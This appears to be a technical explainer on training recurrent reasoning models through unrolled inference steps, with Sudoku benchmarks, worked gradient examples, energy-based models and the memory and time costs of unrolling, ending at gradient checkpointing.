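# Training recurrent reasoning by backpropagation through unrolled inference steps

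## Recurrent reasoning and iterative inference

A recurrent reasoning model is a neural network that applies one small block of computation to its own internal state many times before it answers. Given a Sudoku grid, for example, the model repeatedly revises an array of numbers that encodes its progress, then reads a completed grid off the result. One way to train such a model is backpropagation through unrolled inference steps, which treats each application of the block as a layer of a single deep network and traces the error in the final answer back through the layers. The method dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Interest in training recurrent models of this kind returned in 2025, when networks with 5 to 27 million parameters learned, from about a thousand examples, to solve puzzles that a network of similar size could not solve in a single pass.

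### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. For Sudoku, the input encodes the printed digits, and the output gives a probability for every digit from 1 to 9 in each of the 81 cells.

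Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice for Sudoku is the cross-entropy, which takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit in each cell and adds up the results. The loss is zero when the network puts probability 1 on every correct digit, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An update moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this over many batches of puzzles. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward sweep, from the output layer to the input layer, using a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network forwards.

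### One network applied many times

A feedforward network sends its input through its layers once and stops. A recurrent reasoning model instead repeats the update

z ← f(z, x)

where x is the encoded problem, z is the recurrent state (the array of numbers that the model keeps revising) and f is a network whose weights stay the same throughout. One application of f is an inference step. The model starts from an initial state, which may be a fixed vector or random noise, takes K inference steps, and passes the last state to a small output layer that produces the answer. Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues (2026), in *C-voting*, note that because f is identical at every step, the model is a dynamical system, a fixed rule that moves a point through a space of states. One can therefore ask of it what one would ask of a pendulum: whether it comes to rest, where, and how far a small push carries it.

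For most of their history, recurrent networks read sequences, taking one step for each new input, such as a word, a sound sample or a day's prices. The length of the sequence fixed the number of steps, and much of the difficulty lay in remembering early inputs until they mattered. Recurrent reasoning models instead use every step to process a single input that never changes. The designer chooses the number of steps, and the state can settle because the input stays fixed.

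A model can be recurrent in one sense but not the other. For example, an experiment in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a GRU, a classic recurrent network for sequences, as a non-recurrent baseline because it makes a single pass over the puzzle.

Sudoku shows why repeated steps help. Suppose a row has two empty cells, A and B, and lacks only a 3 and an 8. A's column already contains a 3, so A must be 8. B's column and box allow both digits, so B can be identified as 3 only after A is filled in. The 3 in A's column is outside B's row, column and box, so it can affect B only through A, which takes a second step. Filling in B may then determine a third cell in B's column.

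*Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) trains a network to solve Sudoku by passing messages between cells. Each of the 81 cells has a state vector. At every step, each cell sends a message to the 20 cells that share its row, column or box, sums the messages it receives, and updates its state. All cells and steps use the same message and update functions. After training with 32 steps, the network solved 94.1% of puzzles with 17 given digits, the smallest number that can determine a unique solution, and 96.6% when run for 64 steps. Even easy puzzles with 33 givens took about 10 steps. A version restricted to one step solved none of the 17-given puzzles.

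The order in which cells are filled also matters. The models in *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fill a grid a few cells at a time. In 45.6% of 287 puzzles that the paper's model solved and its baseline did not, the baseline had committed too early to a digit in a cell that still had several candidates.

A feedforward network could in principle do the same work with many layers, each with its own weights. It would then have to learn the rules of Sudoku separately in each layer, and in practice such networks do badly on hard puzzles. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, two weight-sharing versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, solved 51.4% and 48.4% of a 500-puzzle test set, while a plain Transformer and the GRU solved almost none. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*,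 report a wider gap, 98.41% for their recurrent model against 18.3% for a non-recurrent control. These comparisons show that repetition with shared weights works, but not how much of the gain comes from the sharing and how much from the extra depth, because a recurrent model also does far more computation on each puzzle.

### Unrolling, effective depth, Jacobian and fixed point

Unrolling means writing K inference steps as a chain of K copies of f, each passing its output to the next. The chain computes exactly what the loop computes. It looks like an ordinary deep network, except that all the copies share their weights, so changing a weight changes it in every copy.

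The effective depth of a network is the number of layers its input passes through, counting a repeated layer each time it is applied. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) applies a two-layer network 21 times before each weight update, for an effective depth of 42 layers. The model can repeat this process 16 times, carrying its state forward, to reach 672 layers with the same two layers of weights. A feedforward network needs more weights to go deeper, so the Sudoku baseline in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) needed 42 distinct blocks to match the 42-layer depth.

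A one-number model is enough to explain the other two terms. Let f(z, x) = 0.5z + x, with x = 1 and a starting state of 0. The successive states are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on, approaching 2. The state 2 is a fixed point, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The Jacobian describes how the next state responds to a small change in the current one. Here it is 0.5, so changing the state by 0.1 changes the next state by 0.05 and the one after by 0.025. If it were 1.5, the change would grow at every step.

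When the state holds many numbers, the Jacobian is a matrix whose entries give how much each number in the next state changes when each number in the current state changes. The Sudoku model in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) has a state of 97 rows of 512 numbers, 49,664 in all, so its Jacobian has about 2.5 billion entries. Training software never writes out this matrix and computes only its product with a vector. In a real network the Jacobian also changes as the state changes, and the update rule doesn't guarantee that a fixed point exists or that the model will reach it.

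### Two Sudoku datasets with similar names

Conventional programs solve any 9×9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second, as Palm and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers still use the puzzle because solving it takes many dependent steps and anyone can check the answer. A solution counts only if the whole grid is correct. Two datasets dominate the literature, and they define difficulty differently.

Palm and colleagues made the puzzles that Kubo and colleagues, among others, call Sudoku-hard. They started from a collection of 49,151 puzzles with 17 givens, revealed between 0 and 17 more digits of each solution, and relabelled the digits at random. Puzzles with fewer givens are considered harder here.

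In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the number of clues is a poor measure of a Sudoku's difficulty. They reason that if 17 clues determine a unique grid, each must carry information that the others do not, and such clues tend to open many direct routes to the solution. Their dataset, Sudoku-Extreme, mixes easy puzzles with ones that the Sudoku community regards as exceptionally hard. They measure difficulty by the number of times a solver program called tdoku has to guess and backtrack. Sudoku-Extreme puzzles require an average of 22 backtracks, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles.

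| | Sudoku-hard | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Palm and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| Training puzzles | 180,000 | 1,000, usually with 1,000 shuffled copies of each |
| Test puzzles | 18,000 | about 423,000 |
| Measure of difficulty | 17 to 34 given digits | 0 to 289 backtracks, 22 on average |

A score on one is weak evidence of performance on the other, and scores reported under the same name can also measure different things. Some researchers train on the 180,000 Sudoku-hard puzzles. Kubo and colleagues train on 9,000 easier boards with 31 to 42 givens and use Sudoku-hard only to test whether the skill carries over. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) follows the same procedure under the name Sudoku-OOD, for "out of distribution". The "Hard Sudoku" of *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) is a set of 1,000 puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme test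 data.

Sudoku-Extreme also has a larger variant with 3.8 million training puzzles. On this variant, a feedforward Transformer that had solved nothing after training on 1,000 examples reached 16.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to easy puzzles in the data. About 27% of the pool they drew the data from came from easy collections, so a model can score well above zero without learning to search.

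The hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme can't be solved just by deducing a few more cells in each round. A solver must also try a digit, follow its consequences, and remove it if they lead to a contradiction. A recurrent state can hold these tentative digits. Wang and colleagues decoded their model's intermediate states and saw digits appear and later change, in a pattern that resembled trying a branch and backtracking.

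### Sharing the blame for one error

Suppose the model finishes its 32nd step with a wrong digit in one cell. The mistake may have happened at step 32, or it may have happened at step 3, when the model ruled out the right digit and every later step built on that. Both steps use the same weights, so an update that corrects the weights for one step also changes them for the other. Training therefore has to determine how much each of the K uses of a weight contributed to the final error. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

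The oldest method for training recurrent networks is backpropagation through time (BPTT), which unrolls the loop into copies of the network, one per step, and runs ordinary backpropagation through them. Paul Werbos described the general method in his 1974 doctoral dissertation and applied it to a recurrent model of the gas market in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (1988). The version that most people cite came from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in the mid-1980s. In 1987 Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda independently published a method for networks that run on a fixed input until their activity stops changing. Pearlmutter's *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks* (1990) sorts such algorithms by whether they train the state a network settles into or its path through time.

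Palm and colleagues applied the unrolled approach to Sudoku, with a loss at each of the 32 steps. A version with a loss only at the last step was harder to train and performed worse. Small recursive models came next. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of Wang and colleagues, with 27 million weights, solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme in June 2025, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 5 million, solved 87.4% that October. Glass and colleagues list more than a dozen successors up to November 2026, the best of which scores 99.90%. Sudoku-Extreme is therefore close to solved, and its remaining use is comparing methods, because changing how a model assigns credit can move the score by tens of points.

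Current methods assign that credit in three ways. Unrolling keeps the intermediate states and passes the error back through each step in turn, or through only the last few to save memory. The implicit gradient applies when the state has settled at a fixed point, where it satisfies z = f(z, x). Differentiating this equation gives the effect of each weight on the settled state, whatever steps the model took to reach it. In predictive coding, a method with roots in neuroscience, each part of the network compares its activity with a prediction from its neighbours. The activities shift until these local errors are jointly minimised, and the remaining errors drive the weight updates, without a separate error signal sent backwards through the steps.

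## How the gradient is computed through a fixed number of steps

When the number of inference steps is fixed at K, the chain rule gives the exact gradient of the loss. Let z(t) be the state after step t, so that z(t) = f(z(t−1), x) for every step from 1 to K, and let the loss L measure the error in the last state, z(K). For a weight w that all K steps share, the derivative of L with respect to w is a sum of K terms, one for each step.

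### The gradient as a sum over steps

A small change in w alters a state by two routes. It changes the arithmetic of the step that produced the state, and it changes what that step received, because every earlier step used w too. Let D(t) be the local derivative, the rate at which z(t) changes with w while z(t−1) stays fixed. Let J(t) be the Jacobian of step t. The two routes add up:

dz(t)/dw = D(t) + J(t) dz(t−1)/dw

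Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, obtain the full gradient by substituting this equation into itself until they reach the starting state, which does not depend on w. For four steps the result is

dz(4)/dw = D(4) + J(4) D(3) + J(4) J(3) D(2) + J(4) J(3) J(2) D(1)

and for K steps there are K such terms. Multiplying the sum by dL/dz(K) gives the gradient of the loss. Each term takes the direct effect of the weight at one step and carries it forward through the Jacobians of all the later steps. Elsayed and colleagues study models that receive a new input at every step, whereas the x of a reasoning model never changes, but the formula is the same in both cases.

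The one-number model from the previous section illustrates the sum. The update is z ← wz + x, with w = 0.5, x = 1 and a starting state of 0, and w is now trainable. The target is 3 and the loss is ½(z − 3)². The first four states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The Jacobian is w, which is 0.5 at every step. The local derivative is the incoming state, because w multiplies that state. Applying the equation step by step gives dz/dw = 0, then 1, then 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, then 1.75 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.75. The derivative of the loss with respect to the last state is 1.875 − 3 = −1.125, so the gradient is −1.125 × 2.75 ≈ −3.094. Direct differentiation gives the same dz/dw, since the fourth state is 1 + w + w² + w³, whose derivative at w = 0.5 is 2.75.

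### The algorithm

The calculation above ran forwards, from the first step to the last. Backpropagation through time computes the same sum from the other end:

1. Run the model for K steps and store every state.
2. Compute the loss and its derivative with respect to the last state. Call this derivative the error signal.
3. Go back one step at a time. At step t, multiply the error signal by D(t) to get that step's share of the gradient, then multiply it by J(t) to get the error signal for step t−1.
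4. Add up the K shares.
5. Move the weight a small distance against the total.

In the example the backward pass starts with −1.125 and halves the error signal at every step.

| Step | State received | Error signal | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 | −1.125 | −1.969 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.563 | −0.844 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.281 | −0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.141 | 0 |
| Total | | | −3.094 |

The gradient is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from w raises it from 0.5 to 0.809, which moves the fourth state from 1.875 to 2.995 and reduces the loss from 0.633 to almost zero.

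Almost two thirds of the gradient comes from the last step. The first step contributes nothing, because w multiplied a state of 0 there. Other weights can still get a gradient from that step. If x were the product of a second weight and an input of 1, that weight's gradient would be the sum of the four error signals, −2.109, including −0.141 from step 1. The error signal fades on its way back because the Jacobian is 0.5. With a Jacobian above 1 it would grow, and either fading or growth can make training through many steps difficult.

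If each of the four copies of the network had its own weight, all equal to 0.5, ordinary backpropagation would give four gradients, which are the four shares in the table. But the copies share one weight, so step 4 of the algorithm adds the four gradients.

Working backwards takes much less computation than working forwards in a real model. The error signal is a row with as many numbers as the state, and multiplying it by a Jacobian gives another row of the same length. Working forwards, known as real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), means carrying dz(t)/dw, which has an entry for every pair of a state number and a weight. RTRL avoids the memory that working backwards needs for stored states, but Elsayed and colleagues note that it is practical mainly when the recurrence has a simple structure, for example when each number in the state depends only on its own previous value.

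### A loss on the last step or on every step

So far the loss has depended only on the last state. Many designers instead attach a loss to every step, reading an answer from each state and comparing it with the target. The only change to the algorithm is that, at step t, the backward pass adds the derivative of that step's own loss to the error signal from later steps. In the example, the derivative of step 3's own loss is 1.75 − 3 = −1.25 and the signal from step 4 is −0.563, so the error signal at step 3 is −1.813.

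| Step | Share, loss on the last step | Share, loss on every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.281 (9%) | −2.406 (34%) |
| 3 | −0.844 (27%) | −2.719 (38%) |
| 4 | −1.969 (64%) | −1.969 (28%) |
| Total | −3.094 | −7.094 |

With a loss on only the last step, the second state of 1.5 affects the loss only through the fourth state. With a loss on every step, the second state has an error of 1.5 because its target is already 3, and the early steps receive a strong gradient signal that has not passed through several Jacobians.

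The two losses also lead to different models. Training the example to the end with a loss on the last step gives w ≈ 0.81, and the fourth state is exactly 3. A loss on every step gives w ≈ 0.89 and the states 1, 1.89, 2.68 and 3.39. The final answer is too high because a larger weight brings the middle states closer to the target. A network with millions of weights can better satisfy all the losses at once, and the stronger early signal can help more than the compromise hurts, as it did for the Sudoku network of Palm and colleagues.

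On Sudoku, a loss on every step trains the early states to hold the best guess so far. If a cell could still be 3 or 8, the cross-entropy is lowest on average when the model gives each digit a probability that matches its chance of being right. This suits puzzles that can be solved by deduction, but it works less well when solving requires trying a digit and following its consequences, because a confident trial digit that turns out wrong raises the loss at that step even if trying it was the right move. A loss on only the last step allows such trials but gives a weaker training signal to the steps that make them. HRM and TRM fall between the two, applying one loss at the end of each block of several inference steps.

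### Steps that descend an energy

In some recurrent models the network does not output the next state at all. It outputs a single number, called the energy, which is low when a candidate answer y fits the problem x and high when it does not. An inference step moves the candidate a short way downhill:

y ← y − α ∂E/∂y

Here α is the step size, and the recurrent state is the candidate answer. The model is at a fixed point when the slope of the energy is zero. Predictive coding also lowers an energy, but its energy is a fixed formula, the sum of squared prediction errors, whereas in these models the whole energy function is a trained network.

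The forward pass now contains a derivative, so backpropagation has to differentiate a derivative. For one descent step, the two quantities that the algorithm needs are

J = 1 − α ∂²E/∂y²

D = −α ∂²E/∂w∂y

The running example is a model of this kind, with energy E(z) = ½(1 − w)z² − xz and step size 1. Subtracting the slope, (1 − w)z − x, from z gives the same update as before, wz + x. As z goes through 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, the energy falls from 0 to −0.75, −0.938, −0.984 and −0.996, approaching its minimum of −1 at the fixed point z = 2. The second derivative with respect to z is 1 − w = 0.5, so J = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The mixed derivative with respect to z and w is −z, so D = z. Both match the values used above.

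When y holds many numbers, ∂²E/∂y² is a matrix called the Hessian, which is as impractical to write out as the Jacobian. The backward pass needs only the Hessian's product with the error signal v, called a Hessian-vector product. To get it, the software computes the slope ∂E/∂y, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of v, and adds up the results. It then backpropagates through this calculation, holding v constant. The gradient of the sum with respect to y is the Hessian times v, and its gradient with respect to the weights is the product that D requires.

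In step 4 of the example, the error signal is v = −1.125, the incoming state is z = 1.75, and the expression to differentiate is −1.125 × ((1 − w)z − x). Its derivative with respect to z is −0.563, and subtracting this from v gives −0.563, the error signal for step 3. Its derivative with respect to w is 1.125 × 1.75 = 1.969, and the minus sign in D makes step 4's share of the gradient with respect to w −1.969. Both results agree with the table. The procedure requires one extra backward pass for each step.

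### From sparse coding to learned energies

Researchers unrolled energy descent well before they had learned energies. Sparse coding describes a patch of an image as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. The list of coefficients, called the code, is the one that minimises an energy: half the squared error of the reconstruction, plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients that drives most of them to zero. The standard method, ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), takes a descent step on the reconstruction error, then shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. One iteration can be written as

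Z ← h(WX + SZ)

where X is the patch, Z the code and h the shrinkage. Apart from h, this is the running example with lists of numbers in place of single ones. The matrices W and S follow from the dictionary. S is the identity matrix minus a multiple of the Hessian of the reconstruction error, which is constant because that error is quadratic.

ISTA can take many iterations for each patch. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) stopped the loop after a fixed number of steps and trained W, S and the shrinkage thresholds instead of computing them from the dictionary. They first found the best code for each training patch with a slow method, then minimised the squared distance between that code and the network's last state. Their backward pass is the algorithm given earlier. Each step adds its contribution to the gradient of S and passes the error back only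 through the coefficients that the shrinkage did not set to zero. They also unrolled coordinate descent, which is faster than ISTA, and the resulting network matched the accuracy of coordinate descent with a tenth of the computation.

The speed came from specialising. Gregor and LeCun point out that the network has to work only on inputs that resemble its training data, and that nothing guarantees it will approach the true code if it runs for more steps than it did in training. The running example has the same weakness. After the update to w = 0.809, its state is close to 3 at the fourth step but reaches 3.42 at the fifth, and its fixed point is 5.25. The loss was applied to the fourth state, so it trained the model to reach 3 at that step but not to stay there.

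Several later methods keep more of the original one. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) describes a successor that learns only the step sizes and thresholds and still performs well. In Fujita's own experiments on images, an unrolled network followed by a few true descent steps gave better results than the unrolled network alone, and was still much faster than running descent for many steps.

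Gregor and LeCun's network needs no second derivatives, because S is itself a trained weight and the network's steps no longer have to descend an energy. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) kept the energy but replaced its formula with a neural network, in a method called IREM. They argue that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true, an energy that counts the clauses a candidate breaks takes little computation to evaluate. A network that outputs a solution directly would, under a standard conjecture, need exponentially more computation as the problem grows. This argument concerns only what the network has to represent, and finding the lowest energy may still take a very long descent. Du and colleagues hope to train with a short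 descent and run a longer one when a problem requires it.

IREM was trained with five descent steps and a loss on the last one. Some runs started where earlier runs had ended, so that the model also learned from states further along. On the task of finding shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes, its mean squared error was 0.027, against 0.123 for a feedforward network and 0.126 for a conventional recurrent one. On 15-node graphs, the errors were 0.046 for IREM, 1.409 for the feedforward network and 0.108 for the recurrent one.

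Those IREM results come from a model trained by backpropagating through only the last descent step. Differentiating all five steps gave a slightly higher error of 0.029, used almost three times the memory and made training about a sixth slower. Even the one-step version needs a second derivative, since D contains one, but it avoids the chain of Hessian-vector products. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method gains little when the answer is only a few numbers and struggles when it is made of discrete symbols, as in Sudoku. They also list the resources needed to backpropagate through descent as a weakness.

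In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) dropped the unrolling, which they call slow and unstable. Their method, IRED, adds random noise to a correct answer and trains the slope of the energy at that point to equal the noise, so that a step downhill removes it. Each training example involves only one step. The model learns ten energy functions, from smooth to sharp, and descends them in that order when solving a problem. Another loss raises the energy of wrong answers.

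IRED and IREM were both trained on easy Sudoku boards with 31 to 42 givens and tested on the Sudoku-hard puzzles of Palm and colleagues. IRED solved 62.1% of the hard puzzles and IREM 24.6%, compared with 99.4% and 93.5% on boards like those in training. The large gap on hard puzzles can't be attributed to unrolling alone, because IRED also uses a sequence of ten energies. A version of IRED without gradient steps on the energies or the loss on wrong answers reached only 35.0%.

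### Energy-Based Transformers

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) returned to differentiating through the descent and applied it to text, video and images. Their Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) reads a context and a candidate prediction and outputs the energy of the pair. For text, the candidate is a list of 50,277 numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and it starts as random noise. At each step the model converts the list into probabilities, computes the energy, and takes a gradient descent step on the numbers to reduce it. After two or three steps, the loss is the usual cross-entropy against the token that came next.

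Gladstone and colleagues trained two variants. The S1 models compute a loss after every descent step and detach the prediction between steps, so each step is trained only on its own error. The S2 models compute the loss only on the last step, so they leave the steps connected to let the error reach the earlier ones. They also use a random number of steps, random step sizes, added noise and restarts from earlier predictions to shape the energy over a wider region. S1 was more stable, but S2 gained more from extra descent steps after training.

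The second derivative adds a lot of computation to training. By the paper's estimate, training a plain Transformer with N weights takes about 6N operations per token, 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. An EBT step adds 4N for the Hessian-vector product, and processing a candidate prediction alongside every observed token doubles the total from 10N to 20N. One step therefore takes 3.33 times as many operations as training the plain Transformer, and the two-step models take 6.66 times as many.

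The work's main claim is that EBTs improve faster as they grow than Transformer++, a standard modern Transformer recipe. They improved up to 35% faster with more data, larger batches and greater depth, and slightly faster with more weights and more computation. In the video experiments, the EBTs had a higher loss than the plain models at the sizes tested. Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to outperform the plain models at much larger scale, but this is an extrapolation from models of up to 800 million weights.

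A comparison of one small text model of each kind gave mixed results on perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Text | Transformer++ | EBT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training-style text | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
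| Bracket matching (Dyck languages) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The EBT did worse than a plain Transformer on the kind of text it had trained on, but better on three of the four other datasets. Running more descent steps and choosing among several candidates at test time improved its perplexity on these unfamiliar datasets by up to 29%. A plain Transformer cannot use more computation on a single token. In image denoising, the EBT beat a diffusion model, the standard method, with 3 forward passes instead of 300. At a noise level higher than in training, its signal-to-noise ratio was 23.3 decibels, compared with 19.6 for the diffusion model. The EBT reduces computation by less than a factor of 100 because each of its steps also needs a backward pass.

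The energy can also be used to choose between answers, by generating several and keeping the one with the lowest energy. Gladstone and colleagues report that this cut perplexity on the bracket task by 10 to 14% late in training, but on their other benchmarks the gain did not grow in the same way as training continued. Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-Guided Recursive Model*, tested an S2 model on ordinary text, with eight candidates for each prediction. Keeping the one with the lowest energy reduced perplexity from 44.189 to 44.180, or 0.02%, while averaging all eight reduced it by 0.09%. Their model had trained for about a tenth as many steps, which may explain part of the difference, but on ordinary text its learned energy was almost no help in telling better predictions from worse ones.

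The step size α had to be large, between 5 and 500 for text and 30,000 for video, or the gradients kept growing as training went on. Gladstone and colleagues expected more descent steps to give better results, but could not train stably with more than three because the chain of derivatives became too long.

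## What unrolling costs in memory and time

Backpropagation through time gives the exact gradient, but the backward pass needs values from every step it differentiates. In the running example, z ← wz + x, each step's share of the gradient was the error signal times the state the step received. Computing the four shares therefore required all four incoming states (0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75).

### Memory grows with the gradient horizon

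In a real network, the backward pass needs more than the states. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the gradient for one weight is the error signal at the layer's output times the input that the weight multiplied. The software therefore has to keep the input to every matrix multiplication, as well as the input to each nonlinear function, because the function's slope depends on it. Researchers call these intermediate values activations. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* (2016) attributes BPTT's high memory use to storing them at every step.

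The weights occupy the same space however many steps the model takes, since all the copies share them. Activations differ from step to step, so the memory they occupy is roughly

differentiated steps × activations per step × examples in the batch

Steps before the gradient horizon do not add to this product, because the software keeps only the latest state as it runs them and overwrites everything else. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) train networks similar to the Sudoku model of Palm and colleagues. They also find that activation memory and backward computation grow with the gradient horizon, while forward computation grows with the total number of steps.

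Even a tiny model can therefore fill a large GPU's memory. One comparison model, with about 16,000 weights (some 64 kilobytes), learned to place queens on a 10×10 chessboard so that none attacks another. With full BPTT it trained at 64 and 128 steps, but 256 steps did not fit on a single Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory.

### The count for the Tiny Recursive Model

TRM saves memory by backpropagating through only part of its computation. Its state consists of two arrays, a current answer y and a latent array z that serves as working memory. One recursion updates z six times and then y once, using the same two-layer network each time, so it passes through 7 × 2 = 14 layers. A supervision step runs three recursions, or 42 layers. TRM runs the first two without recording activations, detaches the state, and backpropagates through the third, so it stores activations for only 14 of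 the 42 layers.

After the weight update, TRM discards the activations and carries the two arrays, detached, into the next supervision step. Sixteen supervision steps add up to 672 layers, but TRM never stores activations for more than 14 of them at once, about 2%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on 768 puzzles at a time. With 81 cells per puzzle and 512 numbers per cell, one array for the batch holds 32 million numbers, or 127 megabytes at four bytes each. As a rough estimate, storing one such array per layer would take 1.8 gigabytes for 14 layers and 86 gigabytes for all 672. Real layers keep several arrays, so the true figures are higher. The Sudoku experiments ran on one Nvidia L40S GPU, which the paper lists as having 40 gigabytes of memory.

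Jolicoeur-Martineau also varied the number of latent updates and recursions, and two of the configurations ran out of memory:

| Latent updates per recursion | Recursions per supervision step | Effective depth | Layers stored | Sudoku-Extreme score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 81.9% |
| 6 | 3 | 42 | 14 | 87.4% |
| 8 | 4 | 72 | 18 | 84.2% |
| 6 | 6 | 84 | 14 | 85.8% |
| 12 | 3 | 78 | 26 | out of memory |
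| 12 | 6 | 156 | 26 | out of memory |

The model with an effective depth of 84 trained because it stored only 14 layers, while the one with a depth of 78 stored 26 and did not train. HRM trained at a depth of 168 because it differentiates only the last application of each of its two four-layer networks, and so stores 8 layers. Among the TRM configurations that fit in memory, going beyond 42 layers did not raise the score, so the ones that failed may not have done much better on Sudoku. Jolicoeur-Martineau did not test whether harder problems would benefit from more recursions.

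Training on Sudoku generally took less than 36 hours on the one GPU. Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes, took under 24 hours on four L40S GPUs. ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract grid puzzles, took about three days on four H100s. Maze-Hard and ARC-AGI grids have up to 900 cells, 11 times as many as a Sudoku, and the activations grow accordingly.

### Time grows with the number of steps

A GPU can process all the cells of all the puzzles in a batch at once, but it can't begin an inference step until the previous one has finished, because each step takes the previous state as its input. The backward pass must also go through the steps one at a time, in reverse order. Adding steps therefore lengthens training even when the hardware has capacity to spare. However, the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) warns that effective depth alone does not determine the amount of computation or the runtime,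 since a wide layer takes more work than a narrow one.

Training by unrolling is slow even for small networks. One of the Sudoku models of Salvatori and colleagues has about 33,000 weights. Each weight update takes 96 inference steps, and backpropagation goes through at most 24 of them. A run of 180,000 updates therefore takes about 17 million sequential steps. It took eight to nine hours on an H100 that was often running a second job, or under 2 milliseconds per step.

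*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) measures how training time depends on the number of steps for two methods that let a language model reason internally. In Coconut, the model feeds an internal vector back to itself as its next input for several steps, and BPTT trains the whole chain. In Thinking States, the paper's own method, the model writes short notes in ordinary language as it reads the input, compresses each note into a state, and adds the state to the next chunk of input.

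In a test that timed one forward and backward pass on a single 128-token input (batch size 1), Coconut's time rose linearly with the number of latent steps, to about ten times as long at 10 steps. The time for Thinking States stayed almost constant. Its training data already contain the correct notes, so every chunk can start from the right state without waiting for the model to produce it, and all the chunks run in parallel. A single short input probably leaves much of a GPU idle, so this test mostly measures the length of the chain, and the ratio might differ for large batches.

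Thinking States is fast because it uses extra labels. For maths word problems, Amos and colleagues used a larger language model to mark where in the question each known solution step becomes possible. Recurrent reasoning models have no such labels. A Sudoku dataset, for example, gives the finished grid but not the state the model should hold after each step.

The steps also take time after training. When Amos and colleagues raised the number of latent steps in Coconut from 6 to 21, its speedup over a model that writes out its reasoning fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. Accuracy was 32.65% in both cases.

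HRM and TRM limit the time spent on each training puzzle with a small output that predicts whether the current answer is correct. When it predicts that the answer is correct, training moves on to another puzzle. In HRM, this cut the average number of supervision steps per Sudoku-Extreme puzzle from 16 to fewer than 2. HRM's version needed a second forward pass for every weight update, and TRM removed that pass with no significant change in accuracy. Both models still run all 16 supervision steps when tested.

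### Measurements on looped language models

The same problems arise at a larger scale in language models that repeat a block of layers. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports peak memory for one such model with a batch of 8 on each device. Backpropagating through the last 5 repetitions took 48 gigabytes, the last 10 took 86, and the last 15 took 124. Each repetition adds 7.6 gigabytes to a fixed amount of about 10. At this rate 30 repetitions would need 238 gigabytes, and the paper reports that a run with 30 exceeded the device's memory.

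Most developers of looped models limit how many loops they backpropagate through. According to *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026), Huginn and Parcae use limits chosen by hand, while Ouro apparently backpropagates through all its loops. Huginn backpropagates through only its last eight loops.

Repeating a block takes as much computation as running the same number of separate layers, but it adds no weights. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 language models to measure the benefit of repetition. A model with 410 million weights that ran its shared block four times predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion. Skipping the backward pass for half of the loops saved roughly 30% of the training computation.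 On maths word problems and simple reasoning tests, looped and ordinary models showed no consistent difference, though the models may have been too small to reveal one. Recurrent models' large advantage on Sudoku, where both kinds learn from a thousand examples, does not carry over to predicting text at equal computation.

### Recomputing instead of storing

Gradient checkpointing reduces memory without changing the gradient. The software saves the state at only a few steps, called checkpoints, and discards the other activations. During the backward pass, it recomputes them by rerunning the steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

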